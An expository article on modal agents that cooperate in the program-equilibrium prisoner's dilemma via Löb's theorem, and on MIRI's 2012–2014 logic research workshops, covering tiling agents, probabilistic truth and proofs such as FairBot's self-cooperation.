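# Modal agents, robust cooperation and the MIRI research workshops of 2012 to 2014

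## The prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other

Modal agents are idealised computer programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard example of a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. A modal agent reads its opponent's source code and chooses its move according to what a formal system of arithmetic can prove about the opponent. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) introduced the two best-known modal agents, FairBot and PrudentBot, and showed that such agents can cooperate in a single round even when their programmers never agreed on what code to use. The group developed the work at a workshop that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, held there in April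 2013.

### The ordinary game

Two players each choose once whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. The matrix gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives an example from computing in which two programmers each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Both do better if both open it than if neither does, but each does best by keeping their own closed while the other's is open.

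Row gets one unit more by defecting (D) than by cooperating (C), whatever Column does. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 instead of 2, and if Column defects, Row gets 1 instead of 0. Game theorists therefore say that D dominates C. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that each defection also reduces the other player's payoff by 2 units. Two individually sensible choices therefore produce a bad joint result. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) adds two weaker arguments for D. It guarantees at least 1, whereas C might yield 0, and mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing their own alone. All these arguments assume that the payoffs already include everything the players care about, such as their reputations.

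Some people still resist the conclusion, arguing that two perfectly rational players in the same position will reason alike and so choose alike. On this view, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better for both. Howard found the argument interesting but did not want to enter "the murky waters of free will, determinism and backwards causation", so he replaced the people with programs.

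### Submitting a program instead of a move

In the changed game, each player submits a program. A computer gives each program the other's full source code once, and each program then returns C or D. X(Y) denotes the move that program X makes when it receives the code of Y. If the players submit X and Y, their payoffs are the matrix entries for the moves X(Y) and Y(X). The rules must either exclude programs that run forever or assign them a default move. Oesterheld (2022) suggests D in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*.

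The two simplest entrants ignore their input. CooperateBot always returns C and DefectBot always returns D.

The players now choose programs instead of moves. When a player swaps one program for another, the text that the opposing program reads also changes, so the opposing program may make a different move. D still yields one unit more than C against any given move, but the dominance argument doesn't carry over to the choice of program because it assumes that the opponent's move stays fixed.

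The setting goes back to the 1980s. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore supposed that players modelled as Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) exchange their code before play, but he still regarded cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational. R. Preston McAfee, in an unpublished 1984 paper, and Howard independently found a program that makes some cooperation possible. Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot, and it returns C if the opponent's text is identical to its own and D otherwise.

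Tennenholtz later arrived at the same program and introduced the concept of a *program equilibrium*, a pair of submitted programs such that neither player can gain by replacing only their own. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium. Their texts match, so both return C and each player gets 2. If one player submits any other program, the texts differ and the remaining CliqueBot returns D. No program can earn more than 1 against D, so switching lowers that player's payoff by at least 1.

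Howard calculated the scores in a population of five CliqueBots and five DefectBots, where each program plays every other program once. A DefectBot scores 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A CliqueBot scores 2 against each of the other four CliqueBots and 1 against each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13.

A pair of DefectBots is also a program equilibrium, because no replacement earns more than 1 against a program that always defects. Source-code exchange therefore makes cooperation stable, but not the only stable outcome. Tennenholtz proved that some program equilibrium produces any given plan of play, including random mixtures of moves, as long as each player averages at least what they could guarantee against an opponent trying to minimize their payoff. In this game that minimum is 1. The construction extends CliqueBot. Everyone submits the same text, which assigns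 each player a part in the plan, and if one player's text differs, the other programs switch to moves that limit the deviator to the minimum. The plan can also be unequal. If Row always cooperates and Column cooperates half the time, Row averages 1 and Column 2.5, and a pair of programs can sustain this as an equilibrium.

CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, a property its successors had to match. Barasz and colleagues call an agent X unexploitable if there is no Y such that X(Y) = C and Y(X) = D. CliqueBot qualifies because it cooperates only with a copy of itself, which cooperates back. DefectBot is trivially unexploitable because it never cooperates. CooperateBot is exploitable because it cooperates with DefectBot, which defects and gets 3 while CooperateBot gets 0.

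### The trouble with matching text

Howard himself saw that adding spaces to one line of a copy of his program, and adjusting the stored text to match, produces a second program that cooperates with its own copies but defects against the original. Critch makes the same point with a changed comment, which has no effect on what the program does, and with C++ and Python versions of the same program. Howard and McAfee found the same solution, but Howard wrote his program in BASIC and McAfee specified his as a formula of recursion theory. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, notes that the two programs would therefore have defected against each other if run on a suitable interpreter.

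Howard proposed comparing only the subroutines that handle the prisoner's dilemma, so that the rest of the two programs can differ. A programmer can also give a program a list of acceptable opponents. Both fixes are limited because the subroutines must still match exactly, and a list helps only if its author has thought of the other author's program in advance. Barasz and colleagues object that a list leaves all the relevant reasoning outside the program. They wanted unexploitable agents capable of *robust* cooperation, meaning mutual cooperation that does not depend on the two programs having identical code.

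### Running the opponent

The obvious alternative is for X to respond to Y's behaviour instead of its text. X runs Y on X's own code and returns whatever Y returns. This works well against CooperateBot and DefectBot, but it never finishes against another program of the same design. To find its move, X simulates Y facing X, the simulated Y simulates X facing Y, and so on forever, so no simulation ever returns a move.

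A time limit stops the loop but does not produce cooperation. Howard considered a program that simulates N steps of its opponent, returns D if the opponent has not finished by then, and otherwise copies the forecast move. When two of these programs meet with the same N, both time out and defect, because each would have to run longer than the other to finish simulating it. If one has a much larger N, the program with the smaller limit still times out and returns D, and the other correctly forecasts the D and copies it. Howard noted that larger and larger limits yield an endless hierarchy of forecasters, with "no godlike program superior to all others".

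Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge's *Program equilibrium* (2011) offers another way to avoid the endless loop that can arise when two programs run each other. It treats each program as a condition on the other's output and looks for pairs of moves that satisfy both conditions, without running either program. If two programs copy each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the conditions. If one program copies its opponent and the other does the opposite of its opponent, no pair does. Barasz and colleagues object that the method does not tell a program what to do when there are several solutions or none.

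### Proofs about programs

A program can also work out what another program will do by finding a proof. People do this routinely. Anyone who reads DefectBot's single line of code can tell, without running it, that it defects against every opponent. Agents that work this way need a fixed system for writing proofs, and Barasz and colleagues use Peano Arithmetic (PA).

PA is the standard formal theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms give the rules for addition and multiplication and include induction, the principle that a property holds for every number if it holds for 0 and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule, so a machine can check any proposed proof line by line.

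PA is about numbers, but any text can be encoded as a number, much as a computer stores every file as a string of binary digits. *Gödel numbering* is a fixed scheme that gives every formula, program and proof its own number. Since checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, PA can express "number m encodes a valid proof of the formula with number n" as a claim of arithmetic. For a formula φ, □φ ("box φ") abbreviates the claim that some number encodes a PA proof of φ. This is a different claim from φ itself. If φ is the claim that a certain program cooperates, □φ is the claim that a PA proof of its cooperation exists. Logicians treat the box as the operator of a modal logic called GL, from which modal agents take their name.

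In this framework an agent is a formula with one blank, X(·). X cooperates with Y if the formula is true when the blank is filled with Y's Gödel number, and defects if it is false. Such an agent's move can depend on whether a proof of any length exists, which no real program can always determine. LaVictoire and colleagues present this as a simplification, and argue that versions with a suitable limit on proof length behave the same way.

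An agent that acts on proofs in PA relies on PA being *sound*, which means that everything PA proves is true of the whole numbers. Nearly all mathematicians believe PA is sound. If it were not, an agent might find a proof that its opponent cooperates and cooperate in response, while the opponent actually defects.

### How a program refers to its own code

CliqueBot compares its opponent with itself, so it needs its own text. If the rules do not provide that text, CliqueBot cannot simply include it, because no text can contain a complete copy of itself and anything else. Programmers solve this by *quining*. Howard gives a version in plain English. The text has two halves, a set of instructions and the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to take a candidate text and check that its first half matches the quoted passage and its second half is that passage in quotation marks.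 The one quotation is the pattern for both halves, so the text does not need to contain a complete copy of itself. Howard's BASIC program has 18 lines of instructions, 18 data lines that repeat them and a closing END. It goes through the stored lines twice, first unchanged and then with the word DATA in front.

For formulas the same service comes from the *diagonal lemma*. Write ⌜ψ⌝ for the Gödel number of ψ. The lemma states that for any formula F(x) with one blank there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves

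ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝).

The construction has the same structure as the quine. Let e be the function that takes the number of a one-blank formula and returns the number of the sentence obtained by putting that formula's own number in its blank. Let β(x) be the formula F(e(x)), and let ψ be the sentence β(⌜β⌝). By the definition of β, ψ amounts to F(e(⌜β⌝)), and e(⌜β⌝) is the number of β(⌜β⌝), which is ψ itself. Here β corresponds to Howard's instructions and ⌜β⌝ to the quotation. A version of the lemma with a second blank, for the opponent's code, produces agents that can refer to themselves.

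### What PA cannot prove about itself

The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. PA is *consistent* if it does not prove ⊥, and PA can express this as ¬□⊥. If PA is sound, then ¬□⊥ is true. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that PA cannot prove ¬□⊥ unless PA is inconsistent.

The diagonal lemma explains why. Choose F(x) to be "PA does not prove the sentence with number x". The lemma then yields a sentence ψ for which PA proves ψ ↔ ¬□ψ. Suppose that PA proved ψ. The proof would be a finite object that PA can verify, so PA would also prove □ψ. But from ψ it would prove ¬□ψ, a contradiction. Hence if PA is consistent, it does not prove ψ. Now, that argument is elementary enough to carry out inside PA, so PA proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□ψ, and therefore ¬□⊥ → ψ. If PA also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ψ, and a consistent PA does not. (The same result is a special case of Löb's theorem, on which FairBot's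 cooperation with itself rests.)

PA+1 is PA with the statement of PA's consistency, ¬□⊥, added as an axiom. By the same reasoning, PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency, so PA+2 adds that as an axiom, and so on for each PA+n. In all of these systems, the box still means provability in PA. PA+1 is inconsistent exactly if PA refutes the new axiom, that is, if PA proves □⊥, so the consistency of PA+1 is the formula ¬□□⊥. Each further step adds another box. Anyone who already accepts that PA is sound can accept all of these axioms, since soundness makes them true.

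The difference between PA and PA+1 affects what agents can prove about one another. PA proves that DefectBot defects against any X, but it cannot prove that there is no PA proof of DefectBot cooperating with X. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including that DefectBot cooperates, so ruling out such a proof would mean proving that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do. PA+1 can rule it out because it has PA's consistency, ¬□⊥, as an axiom. If PA proved that DefectBot cooperates with X, then, since PA also proves that DefectBot defects against X, PA would prove ⊥, contradicting that axiom.

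An agent that cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates will defect against DefectBot, because no such proof exists, but PA cannot prove that it defects. Oesterheld explains that if PA were inconsistent, the agent would find a proof for every opponent and cooperate with all of them. Proving that such an agent defects against even one opponent therefore requires PA+1 or higher.

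## The seven MIRI workshops, November 2012 to May 2014

MIRI held seven workshops between November 2012 and May 2014 under the name "Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection", and modal agents took shape at the one in April 2013. Most of the workshops dealt with a related problem. An AI system that rewrites its own code or builds a successor would have to prove things about a program that acts on proofs, much as a modal agent proves things about an opponent that may do the same. Löb's theorem states that if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ", PA also proves φ. The theorem helps modal agents cooperate, but it makes it hard for a system to justify building a successor as capable as itself. MIRI's researchers called this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*.

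### From outreach to research

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Until 2004 it consisted of one person, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on what he called Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI whose goals are good for people. By 2006 it was putting most of its effort into outreach, including the Singularity Summit conferences and the Sequences, a long series of essays. In early 2013, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, its leaders decided they had done enough outreach and movement-building to make research their main activity.

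That October, one MIRI representative gave a more personal account in *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and attributed the change largely to a belief that technical work had to start. A speaker in the same conversation expected the fastest route to human-level AI to be "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which is very different from what someone designing for safety from the beginning would build.

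MIRI ran the workshops to find people to hire, introduce more researchers to its open problems, and make progress on those problems. Hiring mattered a good deal because even at the end of 2013, Yudkowsky was the only researcher among MIRI's five full-time staff. The first workshop, in November 2012, was a week-long experiment with four people. It went well, so MIRI adopted workshops as a strategy.

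### Dates, format and people

The table is based on MIRI's *Research Workshops*, a list of its meetings up to 2018. "Logical omniscience" is the assumption, standard in probability theory, that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. No real reasoner does, and participants in several workshops looked for a theory without that assumption.

| Dates | Place | Participants | Focus | Main result |
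|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–18 November 2012 | Berkeley | 4 | Löbian obstacle | "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" |
| 3–24 April 2013 | Berkeley | 12 | Many open problems at once | "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" |
| 8–14 July 2013 | Berkeley | 8 | Löbian obstacle, probabilities for mathematical statements | A proof that one way of learning mathematical laws has a serious cost |
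| 7–13 September 2013 | Berkeley | 11 | Decision theory | New test problems, partial formalisation of updateless decision theory |
| 23–29 November 2013 | Oxford | 11 | Self-reflective agents, logical omniscience | Early results that the December group developed |
| 14–20 December 2013 | Berkeley | 13 | Löbian obstacle, probabilistic logic | Seven short technical reports |
| 3–11 May 2014 | Berkeley | 9 | Decision theory, tiling agents | Further work by past participants, including a technical report |

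The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, hosted the November 2013 workshop. For the last of the seven workshops, MIRI (2014) invited only people who had attended an earlier one. MIRI resumed the series in 2016 with two more three-day workshops.

Each 2013 workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials on the problems the group would work on. The April workshop lasted three weeks and the others about a week. In April, MIRI wanted to try as many problems on as many people as it could, to learn which problems people could make progress on and who was likely to contribute later. It planned to have all twelve participants there until 11 April and then only the four from the November 2012 workshop, but five people stayed for the whole workshop.

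MIRI counted 35 different researchers at its five workshops in 2013, plus seven visitors who came only for the first day of a workshop. Fifteen of the 35 had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science. Three were assistant professors or more senior faculty, and three were women. Most of the rest were graduate students or independent researchers. Yudkowsky is the only person on the participant lists for all seven workshops.

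Between June and December 2013, MIRI received 227 serious workshop applications. By the time of its review, it had judged 60 applicants promising, and 23 of them attended a workshop that year. About half of the 23 had previously had little or no contact with MIRI, so open applications brought in roughly a third of the year's participants from outside its existing circle. Nate Soares, a Google employee, took another route, working through several textbooks on MIRI's published reading list for prospective researchers. By December he knew enough mathematics to take part.

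First-time participants gave a median answer of 8.5 out of 10 when MIRI asked how happy they were that they had come.

### A probabilistic substitute for truth

The November 2012 group worked around a theorem Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s, that no consistent system of arithmetic can have a truth predicate for its own language. A truth predicate is a formula True(x) such that True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ holds for every sentence φ of the language. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ equivalent to ¬True(⌜ψ⌝), a formal version of "this sentence is false". If True were a truth predicate, ψ would be equivalent to its own negation.

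Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, arrived with the idea of using probabilities instead. Let P assign every sentence a number between 0 and 1, and give the language a symbol for P, so that P also assigns probabilities to sentences about P. "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" asks P to satisfy the following principle for all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

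In other words, if the probability of φ lies strictly between two bounds, P is certain that it does.

Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) illustrates the idea with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If P assigns the sentence a probability below 0.3, then by the principle P assigns probability 1 to that probability being below 0.3. This is what the sentence states, so P must also assign the sentence probability 1, a contradiction. If P assigns it more than 0.3, P assigns probability 1 to the sentence being false and so must assign the sentence 0, also a contradiction. The probability must therefore be 0.3. The principle permits this because its inequalities are strict. P assigns probability 1 to the value lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001, or within any smaller margin around 0.3, but leaves open which side of 0.3 it is on. P assigns 30% to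 the value being slightly below 0.3, which matches the probability of the sentence itself.

Logicians had other ways to deal with such sentences, such as adding a third truth value, "undefined". *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* objects that this makes many useful sentences undefined along with the paradoxical ones. Giving a sentence a probability keeps more information than calling it undefined.

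By Yudkowsky's account, the four participants spent most of the week proving that one version after another of Christiano's idea either could not work or would not help with self-modifying AI. One day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found a version that seemed to work. Their proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which shows that a solution exists without constructing it, so the proof gives no way to compute P. Yudkowsky stressed that the Löbian obstacle remained, and that removing it would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it.

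Readers of the draft soon found problems. One pointed out that the main theorem was trivial as printed. Christiano's group traced this to a missing prime mark, which changed the language the theorem covered. The proof established the stronger statement the group had intended.

Another reader described a case in which P meets all the requirements and still leads an agent to a poor choice. Let G be a sentence that is true if and only if P gives it a probability below 0.1, so that P(G) = 0.1. Action A yields 10 if G is false and 0 if G is true. Action B always yields 5. If the choice of action has no bearing on G, A is worth 9 on average. But suppose an agent calculates the value of each action conditional on taking it. If the agent is already certain that it will take B, the principle puts no useful limit on the probability it gives G conditional on taking A. If that probability is above 0.5,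 as it may be, A looks worse than B, and the agent takes B as it expected. A second commenter had run into a similar problem and thought that applying the theory to decisions would need new ideas.

### Tiling agents and the Löbian obstacle

In June 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, a Google employee who had attended the first two workshops, published a draft of "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI". An agent *tiles* if it can approve building a successor of the same kind, which can approve another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

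Suppose an agent performs an action only if it can prove, in some formal theory T, that the action is safe, and it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The agent cannot list in advance everything the successor will do, especially if the successor is better at finding proofs. It therefore needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe is safe. Let φ be the sentence "action a is safe", and for now let □φ mean that T proves φ. The agent must then prove □φ → φ for every action a.

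By Löb's theorem, a theory T that proves □φ → φ also proves φ. A theory that gave the guarantee for every action would therefore prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones, so its approval would be worthless. The agent can still get the guarantee for a successor that uses a weaker theory. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a later post on the problem, describes this as a limit on trust, where trusting another agent means proving that its conclusions will be true. An agent can trust only agents whose reasoning systems are strictly weaker than its own, so each generation would have to reason in a weaker system than the one before. The same limit applies to an agent that reasons about its own future decisions.

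Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper includes an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each of which extends PA and proves that the next is sound. An agent that uses T₀ could build one that uses T₁, which could build one that uses T₂, and so on forever. The theories are consistent but unsound, because they prove some false statements about the whole numbers. Participants at the April workshop also improved parametric polymorphism, an approach by Benja Fallenstein, then a mathematician at the University of Vienna. It was another attempt to stop the loss of strength from one generation to the next.

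Real AI systems may never face this obstacle. The post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which introduced the paper, concedes that nobody can be certain that solving the paper's problems would carry over to realistic self-modifying systems, but argues that an investigation has to start somewhere.

The paper took about two months of researchers' time. For the next open problem, MIRI tried a less time-consuming method. Yudkowsky explained the problem informally in a Facebook group, and other people turned his explanation into articles.

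### Learning mathematical laws from examples

People become more confident in a mathematical conjecture when they check many cases and find no exception. The July 2013 group looked for a rule that would assign probabilities to unproved sentences and learn from examples in the same way. Its main result concerns Π₁ and Π₂ sentences. A Π₁ sentence states that every number passes some mechanical check. An example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A Π₂ sentence states that for every number x there is a number y such that the pair passes a check. An example is the twin prime conjecture, which states that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2.

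Will Sawin, then at Princeton, proved a limit on rules whose probabilities are consistent with the laws of logic and can be approximated ever more closely by a computer. If such a rule gives probability 1 to every true Π₁ sentence, it gives probability 0 to some true Π₂ sentence.

To see why, suppose a Π₂ sentence is false. Then some number x fails the check with every y. The claim that this particular x fails is a true Π₁ sentence, so it has probability 1. It implies the negation of the Π₂ sentence, so the negation also has probability 1, and the rule gives the false Π₂ sentence probability 0. Now suppose the rule also gave every true Π₂ sentence a probability above 0. A Π₂ sentence would then be true exactly when the computer's approximations of its probability eventually stayed above some positive number. Computability theory shows that no criterion of that form can pick out the true Π₂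 sentences, so at least one of them must have probability 0.

This is a drawback, since probabilities were meant to avoid complete confidence in falsehoods where proof is unavailable. Sawin wrote up the result that same month with Abram Demski, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California whose earlier proposal the group had studied. MIRI (2014) released their report seventeen months later.

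### The September workshop on decision theory

MIRI had already held a workshop on decision theory in March 2010. It led to a mailing list where people who were not MIRI staff, such as Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev, did much of the work. Dai and Slepnev both came to Berkeley in September 2013, as did the independent researcher Gary Drescher, who had also attended the 2010 workshop.

The eleven participants tried to turn loose questions about rational choice into "well-posed problems", and they extended Patrick LaVictoire's work on cooperation between programs. They made some progress on formalising *updateless decision theory*. In this theory, which Dai originated, an agent follows the overall policy that looks best from before an observation, rather than choosing the action that looks best after it. The group also devised new test cases, including the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem. In the original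 Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if they foresaw that the player would take that box alone and leave a smaller, visible sum.

These results are harder to assess than the others. MIRI's list of workshops includes no paper from the September workshop, and the entry still describes the results as being written up, even though the list runs to 2018.

### Seven quick reports

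Fallenstein's *Results from MIRI's December workshop* explains that earlier results had taken a long time to appear even as drafts, so the December 2013 group wrote theirs up during the workshop or in the days just after it. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists the resulting reports, three by Fallenstein and one each by Yudkowsky, Soares, Jeremy Hahn and Nisan Stiennon. John Baez, a mathematician at the University of California, Riverside, attended and published two blog posts about the workshop, one of which Fallenstein recommended as an introduction to its main themes. Baez had already drawn attention to the draft of "Definability of Truth" in spring 2013.

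Hahn's report dealt with Demski's proposal for assigning probabilities to sentences. The proposal builds a collection by drawing sentences at random, with simpler ones likelier to come early, and adding each one unless it contradicts what is already there. The probability of a sentence is its chance of ending up in the collection. If a property holds for exactly 90% of the numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰, then a number in that range with a short description but no known connection to the property should have it with probability 0.9. According to Hahn's report, Demski's proposal gives about 0.5, because sentences about easily described numbers come up early, before the 90% figure constrains them.

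In the comments on *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, a reader objected that Hahn had made a mistake, and gave a smaller example in which exactly one of three sentences a, b and c is true. Each should have probability 1/3. If the process first picks a's truth value by tossing a fair coin, a gets 1/2. The reader argued that this comes from applying the evidence incorrectly, and that the right method is to run the process without the evidence and then discard every outcome that conflicts with it, which gives 1/3.

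Hahn then gave a version that survives the objection. Let q be the sentence "exactly one of a, b and c is true", and suppose the process chooses truth values for a, then q, then b and c. Given that q is true, a has probability 1/2 while b and c have 1/4 each, although the evidence is symmetric among the three sentences. The effect is therefore real in some cases, but the exchange did not settle how much it matters in realistic ones. Demski's proposal also gives weight to simple patterns, such as "not divisible by 10", that hold for 90% of numbers and yield better predictions.

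Most of the other reports concerned self-reference. Yudkowsky's "The Procrastination Paradox" is named after the problem of an agent that must make sure someone eventually presses a button. If the agent can prove that its successor will make sure of this, it doesn't need to press the button itself. The successor reasons the same way about its own successor, so nobody ever presses the button. The theories in the tiling-agents paper permit this reasoning, which is one way to see why they cannot all be sound.

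Fallenstein (2013) presented a partial repair, worked out with Christiano, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*. The theories in the sequence are all sound, but each proves only that the next is consistent, which is weaker than proving it sound.

One commenter doubted that any such sequence could be useful, because a computable sequence of theories can always be combined into a single theory, which an agent could use instead. Fallenstein replied that in the sequences under discussion, the first theory, T₀, already contains all the later ones. The reason to have the later theories is that an agent that uses T₀ can justify building an agent that uses T₁, but not one that uses T₀. Fallenstein added that if the existence of a stronger theory were a reason to reject a theory, nobody could use PA, since PA+1 is stronger.

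On the first day of the workshop, the mathematician Nik Weaver gave a tutorial on his paper responding to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. The paper took a dissenting approach to the whole problem, and Fallenstein later published comments on Weaver's alternative notion of trust between agents.

### MIRI's own assessment

MIRI assessed its year in *2013 in Review*, which the author describes as a personal and qualitative self-review. It is the fullest account of the workshops, but it comes from the organisation that ran them. MIRI estimated that it published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all of 2000 to 2012. The comparison somewhat overstates the increase in research, since MIRI had not made publication a priority before. The review adds that Yudkowsky alone had produced far more in those years if unpublished work counts.

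MIRI expected to hire two of the 2013 participants in the first half of 2014. Its later workshop lists support the general claim. They show Fallenstein, Soares and LaVictoire as affiliated with MIRI by May 2015, and also Andrew Critch, Jessica Taylor and Demski by the end of 2017. All six had attended workshops in 2013.

Exposing new researchers to the problems achieved less than MIRI had hoped, because few of them went on to do independent work on Friendly AI. MIRI thought it needed more experienced participants. Those who came were bright, but almost all were under 30 and had published little. Older researchers would have known more of the related results and been better at getting papers through peer review.

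MIRI also had mixed feelings about how to present its problems. It had found earlier academic work on all of them, such as the papers on program equilibrium that preceded modal agents, and concluded that people with no interest in AI could study many of the problems as ordinary logic or economics. But it believed that such people tended to move on to questions that didn't help with Friendly AI, and that nearly all the new progress had come from people who kept Friendly AI in mind. Critics outside MIRI doubted the relevance of the programme itself.

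The able researchers MIRI hoped to recruit as collaborators had a more practical complaint. They told MIRI that its work was not formal enough, or that its descriptions were so unclear that following them would take more effort than they were willing to make.

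## FairBot and the proof that two copies cooperate

FairBot cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. In pseudocode, with X for the opponent's source code:

```
FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Inside a formula, X(Y) is short for the sentence "X cooperates with Y". Writing FB for FairBot, the definition becomes

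FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

The test includes FairBot's own code, which the diagonal lemma makes possible. Oesterheld calls the program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of opponent cooperation". FairBot defects whenever no such proof exists, whatever the reason.

FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, because it cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with it, and a sound PA proves this only when it is true. FairBot therefore defects against DefectBot. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which some people count as a flaw.

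### The puzzle of two FairBots

Let φ be the sentence FB(FB), "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". Putting FB in place of X in the definition gives

φ ↔ □φ.

Two outcomes seem consistent with FairBot's definition. PA might prove that FairBot cooperates with its copy, in which case both cooperate because of that proof, or there might be no such proof, in which case both defect. The definition doesn't obviously favour either outcome.

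Vladimir Slepnev posed a simpler version on the discussion site LessWrong in *AI cooperation in practice* (2010). A program checks every possible proof up to some enormous length. It returns 1 if one of them proves that it returns 1, and otherwise it returns 0. Asked what the program returns, several readers answered 0. One of them saw an infinite regress, in which the program must determine whether it will return 1 before it can return 1, and so on until it runs out of steps.

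A program that ran its own code would get stuck in that regress, but FairBot only checks proofs, and each check finishes. The question is therefore whether a valid proof exists that the other copy cooperates.

Logicians had already answered this question. Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to the claim that it has no proof, is true and unprovable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about the opposite case, a sentence equivalent to the claim that it has a proof. Martin Löb showed three years later that PA proves all such sentences, including the sentence φ.

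### Löb's theorem and its proof

In symbols, Löb's theorem states that for any sentence φ,

if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

This is surprising because anyone who thinks PA is sound believes □φ → φ, that if PA proves φ then φ is true, for every φ. Yet PA can prove □φ → φ only when it can also prove φ. For instance, nobody knows whether PA proves Goldbach's conjecture. If someone found a PA proof of "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true", then by Löb's theorem there would also be a PA proof of the conjecture. When φ is ⊥, □⊥ → ⊥ is the claim that PA is consistent, so Gödel's result about consistency is a special case of Löb's theorem.

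The proof uses three properties of provability, which Löb set out in the same paper. They hold for all sentences φ and ψ.

1. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ, because PA can verify any given proof.
2. PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of "if φ, then ψ" and a proof of φ, putting one after the other and adding the line ψ gives a proof of ψ.
3. PA proves □φ → □□φ. This is the first property again, but now as something PA itself can prove.

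The first property does not mean that PA proves φ → □φ. A sentence can be true without having a proof.

Now suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence ψ for which PA proves

ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).

In words, ψ is the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then φ". PA then proves each of the following lines.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | The left-to-right half of the equivalence |
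| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | Property 1, from line 1 |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Property 2, from line 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Property 2 again, from line 3 |
| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | Property 3 |
| 6 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → φ | Line 6 and the assumption □φ → φ |
| 8 | ψ | Line 7 and the right-to-left half of the equivalence |
| 9 | □ψ | Property 1, from line 8 |
| 10 | φ | Lines 7 and 9 |

Lines 1 to 6 show that if ψ has a proof, so does φ. This is because PA can then also prove that ψ has a proof, and φ follows from ψ together with that fact. Only line 7 uses the assumption, to get from "φ has a proof" to φ. Line 7 is equivalent to ψ, so PA has proved ψ. Since ψ is therefore provable, φ follows.

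The sentence ψ resembles the one in Curry's paradox, "if this sentence is true, then φ". A similar argument about that sentence appears to prove any φ, but it needs a truth predicate, which Tarski showed that arithmetic cannot define. The argument about ψ uses provability instead and stops at line 6 unless PA can prove □φ → φ, so it proves only the sentences φ that meet this condition.

### FairBot against its copy

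With Löb's theorem available, the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself takes two steps. FairBot's code makes it cooperate if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Here the opponent is FairBot, so PA can read off from the code that

□FB(FB) → FB(FB).

By Löb's theorem, PA proves FB(FB). Each FairBot is searching for this proof, so both return C. This conclusion does not depend on PA being sound, because the code requires only that the proof exist.

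Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Slepnev and call this kind of mutual cooperation *Löbian*. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since verified Löbian cooperation in Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

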